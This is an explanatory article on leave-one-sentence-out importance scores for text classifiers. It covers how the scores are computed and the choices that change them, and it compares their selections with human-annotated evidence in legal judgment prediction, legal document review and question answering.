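# Leave-One-Sentence-Out Importance Scores as Explanations of Text Classifiers

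## How does removing a sentence score it, and what would make the score a faithful explanation?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, an email as spam or not spam, or a patient's notes as calling for immediate care or able to wait. Most current classifiers are neural networks that return a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. The output doesn't include reasons for the label. A person who has to act on the label or defend it will often want to know which sentences led to it.

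One way to find out which sentences mattered to a classifier's "positive" prediction is to remove them one at a time. The more the probability of "positive" falls when a sentence is removed, the more that sentence seems to have mattered. The size of the fall is the sentence's leave-one-sentence-out score, or removal score for short. Evidence selection means choosing the highest-scoring sentences to show the user as the evidence for the prediction.

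Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, would class a leave-one-sentence-out score as a local explanation, because it concerns a single prediction and not the model's general behaviour, and as a post-hoc one, because it is computed on a finished model. Anyone who can submit text and see the resulting probability can compute it without access to the model's weights, which is part of why the method has lasted. Delaunay (November 2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, used the word-level version on a new family of "decision models", which return class probabilities in a single pass and write no text. Companies deploy them for jobs such as routing support requests and clinical triage. Because these models give no written rationale, their users mostly have to probe them from outside.

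### From a document to a ranked list

Write x for the document and f(x) for the probability that the model assigns, on the full text, to the class it predicts. The removal score of sentence i is

s_i = f(x) − f(x without sentence i)

A sentence splitter first cuts the document into n sentences. The model runs once on the whole document, and the class it predicts becomes the target. The model then runs n more times, each time with one sentence missing. A sentence's score is the target's probability on the whole document minus its probability without that sentence. The target stays the same even if the model would label a shortened version differently. The last step is to sort the sentences by score and keep either the top k or all those above a threshold. The procedure takes n + 1 runs, so a thirty-sentence document needs 31, and they can all go to the model in one batch because no run depends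 on another.

Take an invented four-sentence review that a classifier calls positive with probability 0.95.

| Sentence | Probability of "positive" without it | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Great cast. | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2. It is the funniest film I have seen in years, and I would happily watch the whole thing again tomorrow. | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 3. The last half hour drags. | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 4. We saw it on a Tuesday. | 0.94 | 0.01 |

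Sentence 2 scores far higher than sentence 1, which comes second, so a system that shows one sentence would show sentence 2. The review stays positive without sentence 2, at 0.60, so no single deletion changes the label here. A high score means that deleting the sentence changed the probability, but not necessarily the label. The scores also do not divide the 0.95 among the sentences. They add to 0.39, and under the definition they need not add to any particular figure. Some other attribution methods do produce scores that must add to a particular figure, a property called completeness.

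Sentence 3 has a negative score because removing its complaint raised the probability of "positive", although the other sentences had outweighed the complaint. A negative score therefore marks text that counted against the prediction, but the model may have misread that text. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from sentences in film reviews to find words whose removal helped the model reach the right answer. One was "bonehead", in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Another was "best", in a sentence explaining that the best way to enjoy the film was to expect little of it. The model took both words at face value, though neither carried its usual sentiment in context. The score alone does not distinguish such misreadings from real counter-evidence, like the dragging half hour.

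### Choices that change the result

Two teams could both report "leave-one-out scores" for the same review and present different sentences as the explanation, because the formula leaves some choices open. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking means little unless its publishers also state the choices behind it. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. That comparison was between different methods, but removal scores can vary within a single method, depending on decisions that papers often leave to an appendix.

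Many authors prefer log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to the probability p because probabilities saturate. When a classifier is nearly certain, even strong evidence barely changes p. In log-odds, the four scores in the example become 0.75, 2.54, −0.53 and 0.19. Their order stays the same, as it always does for a binary classifier. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, and f(x) is the same for every sentence in the document, so the deletion that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds and gets the highest score. The choice of scale therefore doesn't matter for finding the top two sentences of a single review.

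It matters once we apply a fixed threshold or compare scores across documents. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99 in one document and from 0.60 to 0.50 in another.

| Measure of the change | 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| Drop in log-probability | 0.009 | 0.182 |
| Drop in log-odds | 2.31 | 0.41 |
| Rise in loss, relative to the original loss | 9.05 | 0.36 |

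Measured in probability, the effect of the second deletion is eleven times as large as that of the first. Measured in log-odds, the effect of the first is more than five times as large as that of the second, because the first cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1, while the second cuts them only from 3:2 to 1:1. A threshold of 0.05 in probability would therefore select only the sentence in the second document, while a threshold of 1 in log-odds would select only the one in the first. Neither scale is correct in general. A user who cares how far the model's stated confidence would drop should use probability, while a researcher who wants to know how much evidence the sentence added to the model's internal total has better reason to use log-odds.

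For a confident model, log-probability behaves much more like plain probability than like log-odds, as the second row of the table shows. It is common in work on language models, where the output to explain is text rather than a class. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing an AI agent's actions back to earlier steps, scores a step by the fall in log-likelihood averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target action. Averaging keeps scores from being large merely because the action is long. Li and colleagues used the measure in the bottom row. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and the score is the proportion by which erasing a word increases that loss. (The formula printed in their paper has the opposite sign to the scores they report.) This ratio can become enormous when the original loss is close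 to zero. In their strongest network, the word "masterpiece" scored 104, whereas the highest score in their weakest was 8.3. They took the gap as a sign that the stronger network responds more to sentiment words. That may be so, but a more confident model would also get larger ratios because the losses it divides by are smaller.

A signed score shows whether a sentence supported the prediction or counted against it, while an absolute score shows only how far deleting the sentence moved the output. In the example, absolute scores rank sentence 3 above sentence 4, so a system that displays three sentences would present "The last half hour drags" as evidence that the review is positive. The guarantee about log-odds also fails for absolute scores. If one deletion lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.92 and another raises it to 0.97, the fall is larger in probability (0.03 against 0.02) but smaller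 in log-odds (0.50 against 0.53).

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) instead sets negative scores to zero, divides each remaining score by their total, and counts a passage as support for the model's answer if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Applied to the probability drops in the review, this rule gives sentence 2 a share of 85%, sentence 1 12% and sentence 4 2%, so only sentence 2 meets the 25% threshold. The rule adapts well to documents of different lengths. However, the largest share is always at least 1/k, so the rule selects something whenever any score is positive, even if no deletion changed the output by more than 0.001.

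Long sentences have more words that can change the output, so some authors divide each sentence's score by its word count. Sentence 1 has two words and sentence 2 has twenty, which gives them 0.025 and 0.0175 per word and makes "Great cast." the best evidence. This is defensible if the reader has little time. But it is an odd way to identify the sentence the prediction depended on most, since removing sentence 2 still changes the output seven times as much as removing sentence 1. The sentence splitter also affects the scores, though less visibly. If it cut sentence 2 at the comma, the review would have five units, and neither half would necessarily score close to 0.35.

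Another choice is the removal operator, meaning how the sentence is taken out. The obvious method is to delete it and close the gap. Delaunay compares this with using a mask, a placeholder that stands in for the missing words. Deletion leaves ordinary running text but shifts everything that follows, while a placeholder keeps every remaining word in its position but inserts a symbol that the models in question were not trained on. One can also set the sentence's internal representation to zero or swap in other text. Swapping changes what the score compares. Deletion compares "Great cast." with nothing, whereas replacing it with sentences from other reviews and averaging the results compares it with a typical sentence. If typical sentences in that collection are mildly favourable, the score will shrink.

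In *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) formally require that once a feature is completely removed, the output must not depend on what the feature was. They point out that blurring part of an image, a popular removal method in computer vision, fails this condition because large shapes remain visible. Deleting a sentence meets the formal condition, but if the next sentence begins "That scene alone is worth the ticket", much of what the deleted sentence conveyed remains in the text.

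The formula scores sentences by their effect on the predicted class, while Li and colleagues used the correct class. With two classes, the choice makes little difference because the probabilities sum to one. The scores are identical when the model is right and differ only in sign when it is wrong. With more classes, the scores for a wrong prediction can also differ in size. The predicted class is the relevant one for a user who asks why the model did what it did, and using it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

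The last choice is how many sentences to select. In the example, k = 1 selects sentence 2, and k = 2 adds the sentence about the cast. With signed scores, k = 3 also presents the sentence about the family's Tuesday as a reason for the rating, which a threshold of 0.03 would have excluded. But in a long document with many mildly favourable sentences, each deletion may change the output so little that no sentence meets the threshold. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the supporting text, sets k for each dataset to the average length of the human-annotated evidence. This makes methods easier to compare, but it bases the length of the explanation on how much text people marked, and the model may have used more or less.

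### Where the method came from

Explaining single predictions by removing parts of the input predates the neural networks it is now used on. In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko (2008) applied it to tabular data. They compared a model's output with the output it would give if the value of one attribute were unknown. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the method approximates this second output by averaging over the values the attribute could have taken. The difference can be measured in probabilities or log-odds. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) went beyond removing one feature at a time. They used coalitional game theory, which considers many combinations of features, to divide the credit for a prediction among them, and used sampling to keep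 the number of combinations manageable.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) brought this idea to computer vision to test whether an image classifier was finding the object or guessing from its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering the face of a Pomeranian made the probability of "pomeranian" drop steeply, and when the square hid the face but left a ball in view, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". For a picture of a car, the feature with the strongest response inside the network was responding to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Removal measures only what the network's output depends on, which may differ from what is most active inside it.

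Li and colleagues brought the technique to language. Besides scoring words, they erased single dimensions of the numerical vectors that represent words, and units in the network's inner layers. They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, which is closer to what a person contesting a decision might ask about. Finding that set exactly would require trying every combination of words, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to search for small sets, and ran it on hotel reviews that rate service, rooms, value and location separately. The example review shows how much this approach can differ from ranking by removal score. Sentence 2 has a score of 0.35, but removing it alone does not change the label.

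By 2020, Covert and colleagues could show that 26 published methods were combinations of three decisions: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements for each feature. The grey-square method sets features to zero, one at a time, and measures the prediction. The leave-one-sentence-out score differs only in deleting text instead of blanking out pixels. An extended account, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), ties all of these methods to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, the everyday habit of judging a cause by imagining the situation without it.

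In their framework, the appeal of single removals is that scoring d features takes only d altered inputs. Shapley values, the game-theoretic summary behind the SHAP methods, require all 2^d subsets if computed exactly, which for thirty sentences is over a billion. In practice, such coalition methods evaluate only a sample of the subsets. Delaunay reports that evaluating 512 combinations took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds per input on the decision models. Saving computation is therefore no longer much of a reason to remove sentences one at a time for small, fast classifiers, though it still is for large models and long documents.

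### Faithful and plausible

Whether a score makes a good explanation depends on what the explanation is for. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that earlier papers had often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a heat-map that highlights parts of an image the model did not use is unfaithful, however sensible those parts look.

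An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. A person would pick "It is the funniest film I have seen in years" as evidence of a positive review, so the selection in the example is plausible, and it would remain plausible even if the model had based its answer on something else. Now suppose that deleting "We saw it on a Tuesday" had caused the large drop. That explanation would look absurd, but it might be accurate if the training reviews came from a site where Tuesday screenings drew unusually happy audiences and the model had picked up the pattern. A developer would want to know about this, yet the explanation would score poorly on a test of plausibility.

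Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, worse than no explanation. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or correct labels supplied by people, because both bring in a view of what the model ought to have done. They also object to treating faithfulness as a property that a method either has or lacks, because every explanation simplifies and a long enough search will always find an input for which a method's explanation is unfaithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

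DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two measurements that have since become standard. Let R be the set of selected sentences.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when all of the selected evidence is removed. If the selection contains what the prediction depends on, the drop should be large, so higher is better. A negative value means that the probability rose after the removal. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected evidence is kept. If the selection is enough to support the prediction, the drop should be small, so lower is better. A negative value here means that the probability is higher on the selection alone than on the full text.

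In the review, let R be sentence 2. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, which equals the removal score, as it always does when only one sentence is selected. Sufficiency requires a new run of the model. If the model gave sentence 2 on its own a probability of 0.91, sufficiency would be 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04, a good result. If sentences 1 and 2 are both selected, comprehensiveness also requires a new run, because their separate scores of 0.05 and 0.35 do not determine it. If removing both lowered the probability to 0.45, comprehensiveness would be 0.50, which is more than the sum of the separate scores (0.40), but it could as easily be less.

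Because any single cut-off is arbitrary, the benchmark also averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. It reports the same averages for a random ordering, without which the scores are hard to interpret. On film reviews, random selections scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, so part of any method's score reflects how this model responds to losing text, whichever tokens are removed. With the same classifier, LIME, a coalition method that fits a simple additive model to the outputs on many altered copies of the text, scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency.

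These figures provide evidence about faithfulness but do not define it. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offer their metrics as a starting point. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) draw on a survey by Lyu and colleagues and hold that no known test is both necessary and sufficient, so researchers can use the available tests to reject unfaithful explanations but not to certify faithful ones.

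### What is true by definition, and what is in dispute

A removal score of 0.35 can support two different claims. The weaker one is that deleting sentence 2 in this way lowers this model's probability of "positive" by 0.35. This is true by definition, and anyone can check it by running the model twice and subtracting, as long as the model returns the same output for the same input. Some hosted language models do not do this reliably. The weaker claim is sometimes all a user needs. For example, it is enough for an applicant who wants to know whether leaving out a paragraph would have helped.

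The stronger claim is that the model relied on sentence 2 more than on any other when it processed the full review. People usually take "the evidence for the prediction" to mean this, but it does not follow from the subtraction. The model produced 0.95 from all four sentences and 0.60 from a different text, so the claim also requires the premise that the effect of removing a sentence shows what it contributed when present. This premise can fail because the shortened text is unlike anything in the training data and the model handles it erratically. It can also fail because another sentence makes the same point and sustains the prediction once the first is removed. Separately, readers may misinterpret the score by crediting the whole sentence, although the model may have responded only to the word "funniest" and would have done the same for "not the funniest".

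A sentence's removal score, measured in log-odds, exactly equals its contribution if the model's log-odds are a constant plus a separate contribution from each sentence, with no interaction between them. Logistic regression on word counts, a standard classifier before neural networks, works this way, and a sentence's score is the sum of the weights of its words. The match is slightly off when the score is measured in probability, because the same contribution produces a smaller drop in a document about which the model is nearly certain. Neural networks process words in context and don't guarantee that sentences contribute separately. Jacovi and Goldberg call the idea that parts of the input contribute independently the linearity assumption, and they find that heat-map explanations rely on it, as do the tests that check those explanations by erasing text. They list it as something researchers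 assume and are careful not to endorse it.

Another assumption in the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain both alike. Removal scores meet this requirement if two classifiers give the same outputs on every possible text, because the scores depend only on outputs. But classifiers are normally compared on complete documents. Two of them could agree on every review anyone has written and still disagree about reviews with a sentence missing, and then their removal scores would differ. A defender of the method will reply that this disagreement exposes a real difference in how the models use the text, which the complete reviews concealed. A critic will say that it shows only how each model copes with damaged input. Both accept the scores themselves, so calculating them more precisely will not settle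 the dispute.

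## How closely do the selected sentences match the evidence people mark?

The most direct way to judge a selection of sentences is to compare it with the sentences people mark as justifying the correct label, known as human-annotated evidence or gold rationales. Agreement between the two measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but it indicates what an informed reader is likely to think of the selection. Several teams have measured this agreement for removal scores, mostly on legal documents.

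### Measuring the overlap

Precision is the share of selected sentences that an expert also marked as evidence. Recall is the share of the expert's sentences that the method selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union, divides the number of sentences in both the selected and marked sets by the number in at least one of them. Overlap-min divides the number of shared sentences by the size of the smaller set, and overlap-max divides it by the size of the larger one.

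| Measure | 4 selected, 3 of them marked | 16 selected, 5 of them marked | 8 selected at random, 2 of them marked on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Overlap-min | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Overlap-max | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A system that selects sixteen of the twenty sentences has explained very little, yet its recall and overlap-min are perfect. Recall never falls as a selection grows. Overlap-min equals the larger of precision and recall, so it rises when either the method or the expert marks nearly every sentence. Overlap-max equals the smaller of the two. F1 and Jaccard rank selections from the same document in the same order, because Jaccard is F1/(2 − F1), but Jaccard gives lower numbers. The random column shows that a selection made without looking at the text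 still scores above zero on every measure. A score of 0.3 may therefore be good or worthless, depending on how much text the method selected and how much the expert marked.

Experts often mark phrases instead of whole sentences, so their markings cannot be matched one to one with the selected sentences. Many teams therefore compare the wording of the selected and marked text, using measures designed for machine translation and summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Partial matches raise these scores, but so do common words such as "the" and "court". Two passages from one judgment share many such words even if they have no sentence in common, so a ROUGE-L of 0.4 does not mean that the selected and marked text overlap on 40% of the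 evidence.

### Indian Supreme Court appeals

Most later work on court cases builds on the comparison that Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) ran in *ILDC for CJPE*. Their corpus holds 34,816 cases from the Supreme Court of India, from 1947 to April 2020. They removed the closing section that states the decision from each document and trained models to predict from the rest whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Five legal experts, a law professor and his students, read the same 56 test cases. Working separately, they predicted each decision, marked the sentences they thought explained it, and ranked those sentences. Rank 1 was for sentences that led immediately to the decision, rank 2 for those that contributed to it, rank 3 for signs of disagreement with the lower court, and rank 4 or below for essential facts.

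The best model works in two stages because the cases are too long to process in one pass. XLNet, a language model from 2019, processes overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and turns each into a vector. A smaller recurrent network then takes the vectors in order and estimates the probability that the appeal succeeded. This model predicted 78% of the test cases correctly, while the experts averaged 94% on their 56 cases.

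Malik and colleagues chose to remove text after other explanation methods proved unsuitable. LIME was impractical on documents this long, and two methods that trace the output back through the network's layers did not work. Attention weights and integrated gradients, which use the model's internals, highlighted only a few tokens or short phrases.

Their removal method follows the model's two stages. It first masks each chunk's vector in turn and scores the chunk by the drop in the probability of the predicted decision. Then, within every chunk that has a positive score, it masks each sentence in turn and divides the fall in XLNet's output for that decision by the sentence's length. It selects roughly the top 40% of the sentences in each of these chunks. The sentence scores come from XLNet's output on a single chunk, without the recurrent network that makes the final prediction, so they are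 not quite leave-one-sentence-out scores for the full model. Because the 40% is fixed, a selected chunk with almost no effect on the decision contributes as large a share of its sentences as the most important chunk.

| Method compared with | Jaccard | Overlap-min | Overlap-max | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Expert 2 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Expert 3 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
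| Expert 4 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Expert 5 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed with one another much more closely than with the method. ROUGE-L scores between pairs of experts ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, and even the lowest was higher than any expert's score with the method. Malik and colleagues conclude that a machine and a lawyer would explain a judgment in very different ways.

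The overlap-min scores, which were interpreted as a sign of high agreement, probably reflect how much text the experts marked. Dividing overlap-max by overlap-min gives the length of the shorter selection as a fraction of the longer one. This is about 0.70 for Expert 2 and 0.42 for Expert 4. Experts 1, 3 and 4 tended to mark the full line of reasoning, while Experts 2 and 5 often marked the bare minimum. If the method had selected more text than the experts, its selections would be closest in length to those of the experts who marked the most. The opposite is true, so the experts' selections must generally be longer. Expert 4's overlap-min score of 0.83 therefore means that most of what the method selected was within the large amount of text this expert marked.

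Malik and colleagues report no baseline that picks sentences at random or takes the last sentences of each case, but a rough estimate suggests that the method does better than chance. Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024), in *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, counted 3,716 words in the average case and 1,586 in the average expert's explanation, which is 43% of the text. The overlap scores suggest that the method selected a little over half as much text as the experts. Random text of that length would have a Jaccard of about 0.18 and an overlap-min of about 0.43, while the method achieved 0.32 to 0.33 and 0.59 to 0.83.

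A last-sentences baseline would probably be harder to beat. Several of the models Malik and colleagues tried did best when given only the last 512 tokens of a case, and the final chunks had the highest removal scores. The team believes most of the court's rationale is there too. Always selecting the last quarter of the document might match the experts about as well as the removal scores do, without using the model.

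The averages also seem to mix cases that the model got right with cases that it got wrong. At 78% accuracy, it would misjudge about twelve of the 56. In those cases, the method looks for text that supports the wrong decision, while most of the experts are explaining the right one. Some experts also misread a case in which the court rejected a request to review its earlier decision to accept an appeal. Experts 2 and 5 mistook a sentence about the earlier decision for the outcome of the present case, so the evidence they marked supports the wrong outcome.

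Prasad and colleagues kept the model and changed the ranking. In their method, Ob-HEx, masking a sentence gives it a score equal to the rise in the model's loss for the predicted decision, multiplied by the score of the chunk that contains it. They rescale these products and rank all the sentences of a case in one list, so that a chunk with little influence should no longer contribute a fixed share. (If they rescale within each chunk, as the printed formula suggests, the chunk's score cancels out and this advantage disappears.) They compared the top 10% or 15% of sentences with the selections of the earlier method, using only the sentences that the experts had ranked highest. These are the averages over the five experts:

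| Comparison | ROUGE-L, earlier method | ROUGE-L, Ob-HEx | Jaccard, earlier method | Jaccard, Ob-HEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full selections, expert ranks 1–3 | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.312 | 0.331 |
| Top 512 words, expert ranks 1–3 | 0.358 | 0.382 | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Top 256 words, expert rank 1 | 0.242 | 0.291 | 0.188 | 0.216 |

The gains are small and do not hold for every expert. With selections of up to 512 words, Jaccard fell for Experts 3 and 4. The clearest improvement is in the shortest selections, where a better ranking should matter most. The only baseline was again the earlier removal method, so these results do not show how either method compares with selecting the end of the document.

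Prasad and colleagues also applied Ob-HEx to a second model, built on a version of BERT trained on legal text, which had predicted decisions better than the XLNet model in their earlier work. The sentences selected for this model matched those the experts marked less closely, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.41 and a Jaccard of 0.30 for the full selections. The researchers suggest that it relied on different passages because it had learned from whole documents, while the XLNet model had learned mainly from their endings.

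Plain sentence-level leave-one-out has been less prominent on these cases. In *PoliToHFI at SemEval-2023 Task 6*, Benedetto, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) used it alongside two gradient methods in a competition on Indian judgments and came fifth of eleven teams in the explanation task. They also proposed raising the score of any sentence that names courts, statutes or other legal entities. This may bring the selected sentences closer to those lawyers mark, but it adds no information about what the model used.

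The corpus remains in use. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing. *Vichara* (2026), which predicts the outcome of appeals and explains its predictions, uses the same 56 cases and 3,044 from PredEx, a newer, larger collection. The explanation methods have changed more than the test cases. For example, *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) trains large language models to predict the decision and explain it. The agreement figures for removal scores come from older classifiers, built on language models that were public by 2020.

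### Swiss cases, with evidence for and against

In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) tested whether removal scores can separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it. Two law students and a lawyer annotated 108 cases from the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, split equally among German, French and Italian and equally between approvals and dismissals. In the facts section of each case, they marked the passages that supported the court's judgment and those that opposed it. All other text counted as neutral.

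The annotators read the whole case, including the court's reasoning and ruling, while the models were given only the facts. Some of the marks may therefore rest on legal arguments missing from the models' input. All three annotators worked on the German cases. Before they met to resolve their differences, ROUGE-L between pairs of annotators' marks ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. They disagreed most over opposing passages.

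Santosh and colleagues produced about 28,000 shortened texts from 74 of the cases by deleting one to four sentences with the same label each time, without leaving a placeholder. They classified each group of deleted sentences as supporting the judgment if the group's removal score was positive and opposing it if the score was negative. They calculated F1 for each label in each language.

They tested six models. Some were trained on one language and others on all three together, and half of the six had extra training cases produced by machine translation. In the table below, "prediction" is the F1 for predicting the court's decision and "supports" is the F1 for recognising supporting text, both in per cent. The last row gives the score of a rule that labels every deletion "supports", calculated from the published label counts.

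| Model | German: prediction | German: supports | French: prediction | French: supports | Italian: prediction | Italian: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language BERT | 69.1 | 15.1 | 71.8 | 40.2 | 67.8 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual BERT | 67.9 | 17.5 | 69.2 | 42.8 | 65.3 | 13.5 |
| Single-language, translated cases added | 70.5 | 18.1 | 71.2 | 43.1 | 69.2 | 15.0 |
| Multilingual, translated cases added | 68.9 | 20.8 | 71.1 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 15.4 |
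| Joint training | 68.7 | 27.0 | 70.8 | 48.5 | 70.6 | 18.8 |
| Joint training, translated cases added | 70.6 | 22.0 | 71.6 | 45.7 | 71.2 | 19.7 |
| Every deletion labelled "supports" | – | 18.0 | – | 56.0 | – | 4.2 |

Models that predicted better did not reliably agree more with the evidence people marked. In French, the model that predicted best had the lowest agreement on supporting text. In German, adding translated cases to joint training improved prediction by almost two points but reduced agreement by five. Prediction and agreement rose more or less together only in Italian.

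The French scores are much higher than the others because 39% of the French deletions were of supporting text, compared with 10% in German and 2% in Italian. Labelling every deletion "supports" would score 56% in French, which no model reached. In Italian, where the scores are lowest, every model clearly beat that rule. No model scored above 4% on opposing text in any language, and in French and Italian they all did worse than labelling every deletion "opposes".

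It is unclear how the method can label a deletion "neutral". A score has no sign only if it is exactly zero, and a network's confidence almost always changes at least slightly when the text does. Applied literally, the rule would label hardly any deletions neutral, and F1 for that label would be close to zero. Yet Santosh and colleagues report F1 scores of 12% to 19% in German and 4% to 6% in the other two languages. These scores imply that roughly 6% to 11% of the neutral German deletions, and 2% to 3% of the French and Italian ones, did receive the label. Perhaps the team rounded the confidences, so that small differences became zero, or treated a narrow band around zero as neutral, but the paper describes neither step.

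The missing rule affects the other labels too. Neutral deletions make up 60% of the French test, 89% of the German and 97% of the Italian. Each one misclassified as "supports" or "opposes" lowers the precision of that label. Treating a wider band of changes around zero as neutral would correct many of these errors, but would also miss some real evidence with small effects. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure uses only the direction of the change and recommend one that also accounts for its size.

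The comparison is also mismatched because the lawyers' labels refer to the court's judgment, while the removal scores refer to the model's prediction. When the model predicts the wrong outcome, text that favours the court's judgment should have a negative score, so comparing signs would count a correct measurement as an error.

In a separate test, the team replaced the name of the lower court that had heard the case with the names of other lower courts. The name is about seven words in a text of around 350 and should have no bearing on the outcome. Confidence moved by an average of 1.3% to 6.5%, depending on the model, the language and the direction of the change, and some predictions flipped. In Italian, joint training raised prediction F1 from the single-language model's 67.8% to 70.6%, but it also raised the rate of flips from approval to dismissal from 0.1% to 4.9%, and from dismissal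 to approval from 1.2% to 4.2%. If a removal score reflected the model's reliance on the court's name, it would be accurate but would agree less with the lawyers.

### Passages in legal document review

In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's request. Lawyers call such documents responsive and often use a classifier to find them. In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) wanted to show reviewing attorneys which passage made a document responsive, so that they would not have to read the whole document.

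Their data came from a real case in which attorneys had coded 688,294 documents and recorded a justification for each of the 41,739 they found responsive. Most justifications were passages from the document itself. The team kept those between 10 and 250 words that it could locate exactly, which left 23,791 documents. The classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies.

Mahoney and colleagues cut each document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words and deleted one snippet at a time. Each snippet's score was the fall in the model's output divided by the original output, with negative values set to zero. They compared this method with two others, running the same classifier on the snippet alone and adding up the weights of the snippet's most important keywords. They counted a snippet as a match if it overlapped the attorney's passage by more than half the length of the shorter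 of the two.

They gave no random baseline, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The average justification had 52 words, and about two of the overlapping snippets would cover enough of it to count as a match. An average document had 39 snippets of 50 words or ten of 200 words. The table shows the percentage of documents identified by the model as responsive in which at least one chosen snippet matched the attorney's passage.

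| Snippets chosen | Removal | Snippet alone | Keywords | Chance (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one, 50 words | 33.2 | 33.5 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Best five, 50 words | 62.7 | 67.2 | 54.4 | 24 |
| Best one, 200 words | 54.2 | 53.8 | 33.5 | 20 |
| Best five, 200 words | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 78 |

The last row has the highest numbers but is the least informative, because five 200-word snippets cover much of an average document. The best evidence for removal is in the first row, where removal found the attorney's passage about six times as often as chance would. Even there, it did no better than running the classifier on each snippet by itself, and it did worse when the team chose five snippets. Mahoney and colleagues suggest that some documents contain several responsive passages, so that deleting one has little effect.

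With this type of classifier, a snippet's removal score depends largely on the summed weights of its words, so removing the snippet should give similar results to scoring it alone. We can't tell from the study whether the same would hold for a neural network that reads words in context.

### Evidence for answers to questions

Reading comprehension tests are another source of marked evidence. In *U3E*, He, Shi and Wu (2022) removed each sentence of a text in turn and measured the absolute change in the model's output for the correct answer. They used absolute changes because they considered a sentence relevant if it had a strong effect in either direction, even if it distracted the model towards a wrong answer.

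He and colleagues tested the method indirectly on C3, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese with human-annotated evidence for the validation questions. They used removal scores to choose one evidence sentence for each training question, and trained a second model to answer questions and extract evidence, using the chosen sentences as examples of evidence. They then compared the second model's extracted evidence with the human annotations. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of model on sentences chosen for their word-vector similarity to the question and the correct answer.

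| Model size | Evidence F1, similar wording | Evidence F1, removal scores | Answer score, similar wording | Answer score, removal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| Large | 68.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 |

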